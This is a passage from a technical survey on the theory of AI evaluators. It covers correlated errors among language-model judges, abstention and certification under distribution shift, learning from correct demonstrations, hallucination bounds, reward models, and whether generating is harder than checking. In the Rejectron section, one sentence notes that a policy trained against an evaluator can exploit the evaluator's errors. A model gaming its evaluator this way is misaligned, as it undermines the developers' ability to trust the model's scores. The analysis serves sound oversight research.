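Disagreement among several evaluators is another sign that an input is unfamiliar, since they may differ where their training data do not determine the verdict. The developer can abstain when they disagree, but this works only if the evaluators make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often nine language models from seven families were wrong together. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with the less than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

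To express this as a number of votes, let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of k such errors varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Shared difficulty accounted for only a small part of the shortfall. Methods that weight the votes closed at most 11% of it.

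Disagreement among the judges was still somewhat informative. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Abstaining on all other pairs would cut the error rate from 28% to 9% but leave 68% of the pairs without a verdict. With nine independent judges, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

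*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a similar result with a larger panel, whose 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The errors of two judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than each of its members. Gupta and Joshi note that studies also disagree about how much it helps to account for correlations when combining votes.

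More training data can make disagreement between evaluators less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. As familiar examples accumulate, fewer rules fit them all, so evaluators trained on them agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that a small image classifier that averaged over many plausible settings of its last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

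### Abstaining with a guarantee

Disagreement is much more useful if the developer searches for it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for this called Rejectron. It takes labelled training inputs, an equal number of unlabelled deployment inputs, and a class of candidate rules. It assumes that one rule in the class is right on every training and deployment input, which excludes concept shift.

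The method first picks a rule h that fits the training data. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search among the remaining inputs until no such rule exists, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

Few errors remain when the search stops. The perfect rule is in the class and agrees with h on all the training data, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, the perfect rule would count as a rival and the search would have continued. The method also rarely abstains on familiar inputs, because every rival agrees with h on the whole training sample.

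With n inputs of each kind and a class of VC dimension d, set

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method gives a wrong verdict on at most 2ε of deployment inputs and abstains on at most ε of inputs from the training distribution. For a VC dimension of 10, a million inputs of each kind and δ of 1%, ε is 3.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no method's error can shrink faster than one over the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Without distribution shift, it takes about twice as much.

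The impossibility theorems described earlier do not rule this out, because they concern learners that must give a verdict on every input. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the deployment inputs. Suppose a spammer finds one image that h misjudges and sends it thousands of times. A method that decided in advance when to abstain would misjudge every copy, but Rejectron examines the deployment data first and finds a rival that disagrees with h on that image. A policy trained against an evaluator can exploit its errors in much the same way, so a developer would need to repeat the search whenever the policy changed.

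The assumption of a perfect rule matters a great deal. If the best rule has an error rate of η in both training and deployment, the combined rate of errors and abstentions cannot in general fall below a constant times √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%.

### Certifying an evaluator for new data

Rejectron decides input by input. A developer may instead want to know whether an evaluator is safe to use on a whole new data set. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner for this purpose. From labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, it either returns a classifier or refuses. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

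- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's deployment error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a classifier.

The second condition prevents the learner from satisfying the first by always refusing. Rejectron can be adapted to meet both by refusing whenever it abstains on more than a small share of the deployment inputs.

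Klivans and colleagues' main method compares moments (averages of products of an input's features) between the training and deployment data. If all moments up to some degree match, any polynomial of that degree has the same average on both data sets. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The method therefore works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign.

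This takes fewer samples than testing whether the distributions match in every respect, which can take exponentially many, as Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) explain in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. There can still be many moments to check. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

For some rules, the learner can instead work out where rules that fit the training data might disagree, then check that few deployment inputs fall there. The table gives the time needed for several classes, where d is now the number of features. A halfspace is a rule that accepts an input if the weighted sum of its features passes a threshold.

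| Class of rules | Training distribution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold 0 | Bell curves and similar shapes | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one is perfect | Bell curve | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Bell curve or random bits | About d^(1/ε²) |
| Overlaps of ℓ halfspaces | Bell curve or random bits | About d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

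Some classes are much harder to certify than to learn. One is the class of monotone rules, where switching a feature on never turns an acceptance into a rejection. With d features, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2^√d, but any learner that meets both conditions needs time that grows like 2^d. For 100 features, ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and meeting both conditions takes about 10^30.

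These results apply to settings far from those of language-model judges, with simple, known training distributions and small classes of rules. When no rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens to ε plus a multiple of λ, the combined training and deployment error of the best single rule. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

### When every deployment input is new

Even if none of the deployment inputs could have occurred in training, a likelihood threshold may accept all of them, as it did the house numbers. A typicality test will also accept them if their average likelihood happens to match that of the training data. A panel of judges may agree on every verdict and be wrong each time, because nothing in the training data would make them disagree.

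Rejectron's limit on errors still holds, but its limit on abstentions no longer rules anything out. How often Rejectron abstains depends on the class of rules. If the right rule accepts everything inside some unknown interval, a new input between two accepted training inputs gets a verdict, because every interval that fits the training data contains it. A large neural network can usually fit the same training data while giving either verdict on a new input, so with networks as the class, Rejectron would abstain on almost every new input.

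The error limit is also a share of all deployment inputs, including those on which the method abstains. In the example with ε at 3.4%, wrong verdicts make up at most 6.8% of deployment inputs. If the method abstained on 90% of inputs, up to 68% of its verdicts could be wrong.

Klivans and colleagues' learner may refuse the whole data set, even if an ordinary evaluator would have worked well on it. It can also accept when the two data sets have no input in common, because their moments can still match. The interleaved points from the earlier impossibility proof have nearly equal moments, so they would probably pass the learner's test. If the right verdict on the deployment points is "reject", λ is 0 and the classifier is right. If it is "accept", λ is about 1, and the classifier could be wrong on every point without violating the guarantee.

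## Why recognising good outputs can need less data than learning the distribution

The abstention and certification methods in the previous section work best when the class of candidate rules is small. The size of the class also affects how much data a developer needs, even without distribution shift. A rule that identifies good outputs can come from a much smaller class than the distribution that produced them, in which case the rule takes far fewer examples to learn than the distribution.

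Suppose customers ask a shop when it is open on Sundays, and it is open from 10 to 4. A reply with six places where the writer can choose among ten phrasings has a million acceptable wordings. A model that imitates the shop's staff must learn how often they use each wording, while a model that only has to write or recognise a correct reply needs to know just the opening and closing times.

### Counting the examples

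A common measure of how well a model has learned a distribution is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true probabilities and the model's. The simplest way to learn a distribution over k outcomes is to count how often each one occurs in n samples. For an outcome with probability p, the typical error of this estimate is at most √(p/n). The sum of these errors over all outcomes is largest when every outcome is equally likely, and it then comes to √(k/n). Total variation is therefore at most ½√(k/n) on average, and bringing it down to ε takes at most

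k / (4ε²)

samples. For a million wordings and an ε of 0.1, that is 25 million replies.

No method does much better on an arbitrary distribution. Suppose the wordings come in pairs, and the staff slightly prefer one wording in each pair. Finding the preferred wording in one pair takes on the order of 1/ε² replies that use either wording from that pair, so finding it in all k/2 pairs takes on the order of k/ε² replies.

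If the opening and closing times can each be any of 24 hours, there are only 576 possible rules for a correct reply, so specifying one takes about nine bits. A single correct reply is enough to identify the right rule.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because real writing does not follow an arbitrary distribution. If the staff make the six choices independently, 54 numbers describe their habits completely, and a few thousand replies are enough to estimate them. Language models also use such regularities. A fairer comparison is between the number of distributions a developer has to consider and the number of rules.

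*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and quotes the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of learning theory, not to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Learning the whole distribution would be such a step for someone who wants correct answers and doesn't care how often people use each wording.

### Learning from correct answers alone

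In Joshi and colleagues' setting, a learner sees m questions, each with one correct answer written by a demonstrator. It must then answer new questions from the same distribution, and any correct answer counts. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Developers train language models on example answers in this way. If the demonstrator belongs to a known class Π of policies and is always right, maximum likelihood has an error rate of at most

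6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. It achieves this by matching the demonstrator's whole distribution, including the wording.

Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for what is correct belongs to a known class R, and let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. This is a weaker assumption when the demonstrator is always right, because any class of demonstrators can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger, by letting each rule accept whatever one demonstrator might write. Turning a class of rules into a class of demonstrators can make it much larger. A rule that accepts a million wordings fits 2^1,000,000 − 1 different demonstrators, even if we count only those who choose evenly among some subset of the wordings. The logarithm of that number is about 693,000, compared with 6.4 for the logarithm of 576.

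Their method starts by giving every rule in R a weight of 1. For each question, it gives the answer that has the largest total weight of rules accepting it. It then sees the demonstrated answer and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to 0.
- A rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the method's own answer doubles.
- A rule that accepts both answers keeps its weight.

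The method makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, even though it gets no feedback on whether its own answers were right. Each update adds weight only to rules that accept the demonstrated answer but not the method's, and it removes at least the weight of the rules that accept the method's answer but not the demonstrated one. The method chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the added weight can't exceed the removed weight, and the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true rule always accepts the demonstrated answer, so its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles whenever the method makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|.

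With a million candidate rules, the method makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the rules that fit the data can make almost 500,000 mistakes.

To get a policy for new questions, Joshi and colleagues run the method once through the m demonstrations, then answer each new question with the weights from a randomly chosen step. The expected error rate is at most log₂|R|/m, or 5% for a million rules and 400 demonstrations. By the formula in the first section, a learner needs 369 labelled examples to reach the same error rate with 99% confidence. Joshi and colleagues' own bound for 99% confidence has larger constants and requires about 5,700 demonstrations. None of these bounds depends on the number of acceptable answers.

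If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the number of demonstrations the method needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The method also stores a weight for every rule, which is impossible if the rules are all the possible settings of a large neural network. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical version could train language models.

### How maximum likelihood can fail

Maximum likelihood can do badly when the class of rules is small but the demonstrator's habits are unknown. Joshi and colleagues give an example with one question and two candidate rules. The narrow rule accepts an answer y and 99 others. The broad rule, which is the true one, accepts y and 100 others, none of which the narrow rule accepts. The demonstrator always answers y.

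Suppose the developer represents each rule by a policy that chooses evenly among the answers it accepts. The narrow policy gives y a probability of 1/100 and the broad one gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks the narrow policy, which answers y 1% of the time and is wrong the other 99%. More data strengthen this preference, and after 1,000 demonstrations the narrow policy's likelihood is about 21,000 times the broad policy's. In general, if the narrow rule accepts s answers, maximum likelihood is right only 1/s of the time. Copying the demonstrated answer is always right, and the weighting method also answers y because both rules accept it.

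Neither policy in this example matches the demonstrator, who never varies the answer. The developer could allow every policy that gives only answers accepted by one of the rules, but then maximum likelihood can fail on new questions. Suppose one rule accepts only "0" for every question, the other accepts both "0" and "1", and the demonstrator always answers "0". Maximum likelihood learns to answer "0" to questions in the training data, but it may answer "1" to all others, since the demonstrations also fit the more permissive rule. If the strict rule is the true one and most questions are new, nearly all the learned policy's answers could be wrong.

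These examples are worst cases. What a real language model learns from some questions affects its answers to others, so it would probably answer "0" to new questions too. The examples show that maximum likelihood can fail even when the class of rules is small, but they don't show that it usually fails.

Matching the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. Suppose every answer is correct, the demonstrator has one fixed answer to each of 2m yes-or-no questions, and the learner sees m examples. The examples leave out at least half of the questions, so the learner can only guess the demonstrator's answers to those. The total variation distance between the learner and the demonstrator is then at least 1/4 on average, although every guess is correct.

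A learner can learn to answer well from correct demonstrations without learning to grade answers. When all the demonstrations are "0", the weighting method safely answers "0", but determining whether "1" is also acceptable would require a labelled example of the answer "1". Demonstrations can therefore be enough to train a generator and still leave a learned evaluator's false acceptance rate unknown.

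### Several answers to each question

A learner needs fewer demonstrations if it may give k answers and succeeds when at least one is correct. When the demonstrator is always right, Joshi and colleagues reduce the limit on mistakes from log₂|R| to log₍ₖ₊₁₎|R|. With a million rules and nine answers per question, all nine are wrong on at most six questions.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, extend this to demonstrators who make mistakes. The learner then aims to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance. The number of demonstrations needed can grow with 1/ε² when each question has one answer, but grows with 1/ε when each has two or more, however poor the demonstrator is.

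In a simple example, a question has two possible answers, and a demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the more common answer with 95% confidence. If it may give two answers, it can give both and needs no demonstrations.

Increasing k further also divides the bound's term for the number of rules by log k. For a million rules, an ε of 5% and 99% confidence, Chakraborty and Ma's bound falls from about 1,500 demonstrations with two answers to about 600 with sixteen. This further gain can disappear if one policy has to do well under every rule in the class at once.

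The two-answer learner's second answer is useful only if someone or something can tell which of the two is correct. An exact checker would do this reliably, while a learned evaluator would add its own errors.

### A bound that links generating to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-calibrated generator can make few errors only if it is good at a certain classification task. The paper divides all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data contain only valid outputs, with distribution p, and the trained model generates outputs with distribution p̂.

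Any such model also provides a classifier, which accepts an output x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. In the terms of the first section, this turns a probability evaluator into an evaluator of validity. Kalai and colleagues test it on a mixture, half drawn from p and half drawn evenly from all the errors in E. Their bound is

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − c,

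where c is the gap between the probabilities that p̂ and p give to the set of outputs above the threshold. It measures calibration, and it is zero if the model produces outputs above the threshold as often as they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each wrongly accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Wrongly accepted errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

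The other mistakes are valid outputs below the threshold. If their total probability under p is b, they add b/2 to the classification error. By the definition of c, the model generates outputs below the threshold with a total probability of at least b − c. At most |V| of these outputs are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs contribute at most |V|/|E| to this probability. Errors therefore contribute at least b − c − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

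Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date because each one falls below it. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test mixture, so its classification error is 50%. The calibration gap is zero. The bound gives a generation error of at least 100% − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error is 364/365, also 99.7%.

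For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from the training data by counting those that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, a calibrated model should get about 20% or more of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million training examples, the exact theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% confidence. With a million examples, it guarantees only about 8%, because chance has a larger effect in smaller samples.

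A model that always replies "I don't know" avoids these errors but is not calibrated. If the training data always give a date, its calibration gap is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the gap is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound also limits the error of a classifier built from a good generator. If the generator is wrong 5% of the time, and |V|/|E| and c are both 0.5%, the classifier is wrong on at most 3% of the test mixture. No similar result holds for generators built from classifiers, since someone may be able to recognise most wrong birthdays without knowing the right one. The bound gives no information when there are at least as many valid outputs as errors. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with exactly one correct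 option, which applies even when there are only two options.

### Random errors and a generator's own errors

Kalai and colleagues' test draws errors evenly from all possible errors, but a trained generator makes some errors far more often than others. Suppose there are a million possible errors, but the generator makes only 1,000 of them, all equally often, and is wrong 5% of the time overall. Each of these 1,000 errors has a probability of 0.005%, well above the classifier's threshold of 0.0001%, so the classifier accepts them all. Its false acceptance rate is then only 0.1% on the test's errors, but 100% on the errors the generator makes.

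A low classification error in this test is therefore no evidence that an evaluator can filter the generator's outputs. The experiments with the robot arm and with stronger language models showed that the errors left after training are often the ones an evaluator misses. The theorem compares how hard it is to generate outputs with how hard it is to spot random errors, but plausible errors may be much harder to spot.

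Testing the generator's own outputs avoids this mismatch. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that can check whether any output it chooses is valid, and the result is always correct. For a mathematical formula, a compiler could do the check. The learner also receives valid examples, and it aims to give examples like these a high probability while almost never generating anything invalid.

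Valid examples alone may not be enough to learn a model that avoids invalid outputs, especially when no model in the class matches the true distribution. Suppose the valid outputs fill an irregular region of a plane, and the class consists of uniform distributions over rectangles. Maximum likelihood picks the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, although most of that rectangle may be invalid. A smaller rectangle inside the region would miss some valid outputs but generate no invalid ones.

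Checking a given generator in this way takes few questions. If 460 of its outputs are all valid, the developer can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of its outputs are invalid. Finding a good generator can take many more questions. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the learner has to return a member of the class, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for distributions over boxes.

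The proof uses a hidden set containing a third of the features. Outputs that use fewer than a sixth of all features are always valid. Any other output is valid only if all its features belong to the hidden set. The learner needs to find this set, but the valid examples each contain a single feature and so show nothing about which features are in it. A random output with ten of 60 features is valid about once in 400,000 tries, and one with twenty of 120 features about once in 200 billion. Nearly every validity check therefore returns "invalid", which gives the learner almost no information about the set.

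The learner needs only a polynomial number of questions if it may return a distribution from outside the class. The difficulty shown in the proof therefore comes partly from requiring a particular form of generator and partly from the data. Even without that requirement, the learner needs correct answers about any output it chooses, which a learned evaluator can't guarantee.

### When training against a judge helps

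The theorems so far concern how many examples idealised learners need. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask whether the same advantage explains a puzzle in training language models. Developers can train a policy directly on pairs of answers, by fitting the implicit reward model described earlier. They can also train a separate reward model on the pairs and then train the policy to score well on it. The second approach usually gives better results, even though the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the same pairs.

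In an idealised case, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same policy. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy for a given reward model is the tilted one described earlier. Under that policy, the gap between two answers' implicit scores equals the gap between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these gaps, so the policy fits the pairs as well as the reward model does. If every reward model has a matching policy and vice versa, the best-fitting reward model leads to the best-fitting policy.

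To see where practice departs from this, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained Pythia language models to summarise online posts. Both approaches used the same starting model, pairs, loss and training settings. In the approach with a separate reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person, using figures from a later version of the paper.

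| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Directly on the pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Directly on the pairs, twice | 52.2% | not reported |
| With a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Directly on the pairs, then with a reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training steps don't explain the difference, because training twice on the pairs helped less than using the reward model. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries barely changed the result, so the advantage does not seem to come from the amount of generated data. The advantage also remained with a narrower set of pairs, all written by the starting model.

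Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Judging a route through a maze, for example, only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. A reward model may therefore learn a good simple rule from the preference pairs, and training against it limits the search to policies that score well under some simple rule.

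Some of their results support this. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Making the reward model larger than the policy did not help either. Reward models with a separate scoring layer also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than implicit reward models, in line with Razin and colleagues' results on chat.

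The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no simpler than generating, and the later version describes two tests of this. In one, the summaries were two words long, so there was hardly any sequence of choices to plan. Direct training won 21.9% of comparisons, and adding a round with a reward model raised this only to 23.2%. In the other, the ROUGE-L metric scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in the same order, in a human summary that the model could not see. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and a generator that knew it could copy it. Direct training scored 0.354, and the further round scored 0.352.

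Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. A reward model without access to the hidden summaries may be a poor evaluator, and training against a poor evaluator would not help much, whatever the reason for the usual advantage. The two-word test is more convincing, although shortening the summaries changes more than the difficulty of writing them. All the evidence comes from fairly small models and one kind of task, and most of it relies on GPT-4o's judgments. The policies also trained against the reward model for only one round, and more rounds would move their outputs further from the summaries it was trained on.

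### What these results assume about the questions

A learned rule that needs fewer examples may still be unreliable on new kinds of question. Joshi and colleagues, and Chakraborty and Ma, guarantee a low error rate only on questions from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues also assume that prompts come from the training distribution, but they call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. Swamy and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of posts.

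A small class of rules reduces the number of extra examples needed to handle a known, limited shift. If some questions are up to 30 times as common in use as in training, the developer needs a training error 30 times lower to keep the same guarantee under the largest-ratio bound. With a small class of rules and a demonstrator who is always right, the number of examples grows with 1/ε, where ε is the training error, so this takes about 30 times as many. Learning an arbitrary distribution takes 900 times as many, because the number grows with 1/ε².

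No number of training examples is enough for a kind of question that never appears among them. Suppose the shop's Monday hours may differ from its Sunday hours, with 576 possibilities for each day. If every demonstration is about Sunday, one correct reply settles the Sunday hours, but all 576 possibilities for Monday remain even after a million more replies.

The limit of log₂|R| mistakes is an exception. Its proof doesn't use the distribution of the questions, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them. The weighting method would probably get the first question about Monday wrong, and the correct answer it then received would settle the Monday hours. But the limit holds only if the method receives the correct answer after every question, and a system in use rarely gets one.

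## When generating is the easier task

The previous section covered the number of examples needed but not computing time. A few hundred examples may be enough to determine a rule, but finding an output that satisfies it can still take impractically long. Once computing time matters, either generating or checking can be the easier task, depending on whether the checker has to judge an output's validity or compute its probability, and on who chooses the outputs it receives.

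### P, NP and the rule they take for granted

The belief that checking is easier than generating comes largely from comparing two classes of problem, P and NP. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

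*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for text generators based on the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of whole-number weights that adds up to an exact target. An output is a string of zeros and ones that marks the selected weights. With 100 weights, checking a string takes at most 99 additions, but there are about 10^30 possible strings. Producing a valid string is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it in every case unless P equals NP.

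A checker that can tell whether an unfinished string can still become valid sometimes makes generation much faster. Suppose a generator picks bits at random and the only valid string is 20 zeros. If the checker judges only finished strings, the generator has to produce about 21 million bits on average. If the checker rejects each wrong bit immediately, the average falls to 40. But for the knapsack problem, judging unfinished strings is NP-hard, because deciding whether the empty string can become valid is the same as deciding whether any solution exists.

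*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) describes how people extend the comparison to creativity. If a fast program decides whether a piece of music is pleasing, then appreciating a piece means running the program, and composing one means finding an input that the program accepts. In this analogy the program is already written, but a developer who trains a learned evaluator has only examples, and for some kinds of output no fast program exists. John Wentworth similarly objects in the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the comparison supports the belief that checking is easier than generating only for problems where checking is easy to begin with.

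### Easy to generate, infeasible to give a probability

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished two things a learner could build from samples of an unknown distribution. One is a generator, which turns random bits into new outputs with the right frequencies. The other is an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given output.

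In the main example, hidden coin flips determine the output. Each output bit depends on a few of the flips, say three, and is 0 only if all three came up 0. Different output bits can share flips, and the learner sees only the output bits.

An output bit that depends on three flips is 0 in one sample out of eight, so how often a bit is 0 shows how many flips it depends on. Two such three-flip bits are both 0 in one sample out of 64 if they share no flips, one in 32 if they share one, and one in 16 if they share two. Kearns and colleagues' algorithm uses these frequencies to work out the wiring exactly, with high probability and in polynomial time. It can then flip new coins and generate outputs with exactly the right distribution.

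Computing the probability of one output is much harder, because it can require solving a counting problem. In one such problem, each room in a building either has a guard or doesn't, and a corridor is safe if there is a guard at one end or both. The task is to count the arrangements of guards that keep every corridor safe. With three rooms in a row, 5 of the 8 possible arrangements do. Kearns and colleagues' circuit has an output that represents each building, and the probability of that output is the share of arrangements that keep every corridor safe, divided by a known power of two. For the three-room building, it is 5/8 divided by 8, or 5/64. A fast way to compute these probabilities would therefore also be a fast way to count the arrangements, and that would make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly.

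Checking whether an output is possible is still easy. An algorithm can set to 0 every flip that a 0 in the output depends on, set all other flips to 1, and check that every 1 in the output depends on at least one flip set to 1. Generating outputs is also fast in this example, and only computing their exact probability is infeasible.

Language models that write one token at a time can both generate text and compute its probability, as Tewari (2025) notes in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. A model of practical size that wrote only the output bits almost certainly could not match the circuit's distribution exactly, because it would then also compute the circuit's output probabilities. A model that wrote the coin flips before the output could match it, but finding the probability of an output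 would then mean adding up the probabilities of every set of flips that leads to it.

### Easy to give a probability, infeasible to generate

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) presents the opposite case, a class of distributions for which it is easy to learn an evaluator, which computes the probability of an output, but infeasible to learn a generator. Tewari explains that public information is enough to compute the probability of any output, but producing new valid outputs requires a secret key.

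Digital signatures can make evaluating probabilities easier than generating samples. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Suppose each 256-bit message has exactly one valid signature, and each sample consists of the public key, a random message and its signature. A probability evaluator can check the signature and return 1/2^256 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. A generator would have to sign new messages without the secret key, and secure signature schemes prevent this even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

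Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, find the same difficulty in the Ising model, a standard physics model of particles that each point up or down and influence one another. They build a signature check into these influences, so that generating a new typical state amounts to forging a signature. A learner can efficiently estimate the strengths of the influences. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, it cannot efficiently generate new typical states, even with the exact strengths and many samples.

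An efficient learner's outputs almost always fail in one of two ways. They either match the training data after a simple transformation, which Risteski and Vuong call memorisation, or are outputs that the true distribution almost never produces, which they call hallucination. Risteski and Vuong also show that a fast test can distinguish the learner's outputs from real ones. Earlier work had shown that learning to generate is efficient when the strength of the influences is below a threshold, and the hard cases lie just above it.

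### Learning to create and learning to appreciate

For a learned evaluator, a more relevant comparison is between generating outputs and classifying them. Xiao defines "learning to create" as using samples to build a generator whose distribution is close to the true one, and "learning to appreciate" as using labelled examples to classify new ones from the same distribution.

Xiao's main theorem concerns the class of all small circuits, those whose size grows at most with the square of the input's length. An efficient method for learning to create in this class would also provide an efficient method for learning to appreciate:

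1. Treat each labelled example, input and label together, as a single output, and learn a generator for such pairs.
2. Use the method to run this generator backwards. Kearns and colleagues had shown that a method able to learn every small generator would break functions designed to look random. By known results in cryptography, it could then also find random inputs that lead a small circuit to a given output.
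3. To label a new input, find coin flips that would have led the generator to produce it, and read off the label that comes with it.

The theorem requires the inputs to come from a source that an efficient program could imitate. Xiao considers this condition reasonable for physical sources and shows that standard proof techniques cannot remove it. Such a condition can also greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that some classes of rules take a polynomial number of examples to learn when circuits of a given size can generate the inputs, but an exponential number when the inputs may come from somewhat larger circuits.

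The theorem also matters less in practice than its title suggests. If secure cryptography exists, no efficient method can learn either task for all small circuits, so the theorem compares two infeasible tasks. Developers work with narrower classes, for which generating can be the easier task.

Xiao's example of a reversal uses remainders. A number counts as a square if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by a fixed number N. If N is 77, which is 7 × 11, then 25 is a square because 5² is 25, and 71 is a square because 15² is 225, or 2 × 77 + 71. The learner receives random numbers labelled as squares or non-squares, along with examples that reveal the digits of N. A quick test identifies half of all numbers as non-squares. The other half contains equal shares of squares and non-squares, and nobody knows a fast way to tell them apart when N is very large and its factors are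 secret.

Yet producing correctly labelled numbers is easy. For a random number r, the remainder when r² is divided by N is a square. For the values of N that Xiao uses, subtracting that remainder from N gives a non-square that the quick test misses. With r = 4 and N = 77, 16 is a square and 61 is not. A learner can therefore reproduce the distribution, including the labels, without being able to label a number that someone else picks.

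A test writer who generates questions together with their answers can know the right verdict on questions that no available evaluator could grade. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, note that it is not hard to generate factoring problems with their answers, although no known method solves such problems efficiently on average. *Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) studies generators that produce an output along with a proof of its validity, where someone given only the output almost certainly could not find the proof.

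### When an accurate classifier makes a poor generator

For some natural classes of rules, learning to generate can instead be harder than learning to classify. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) considers several classes for which efficient methods can learn to classify random strings. In one class, each rule is a list of conditions, and each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. Under a plausible cryptographic assumption, learning to generate random valid strings from examples is infeasible for these classes.

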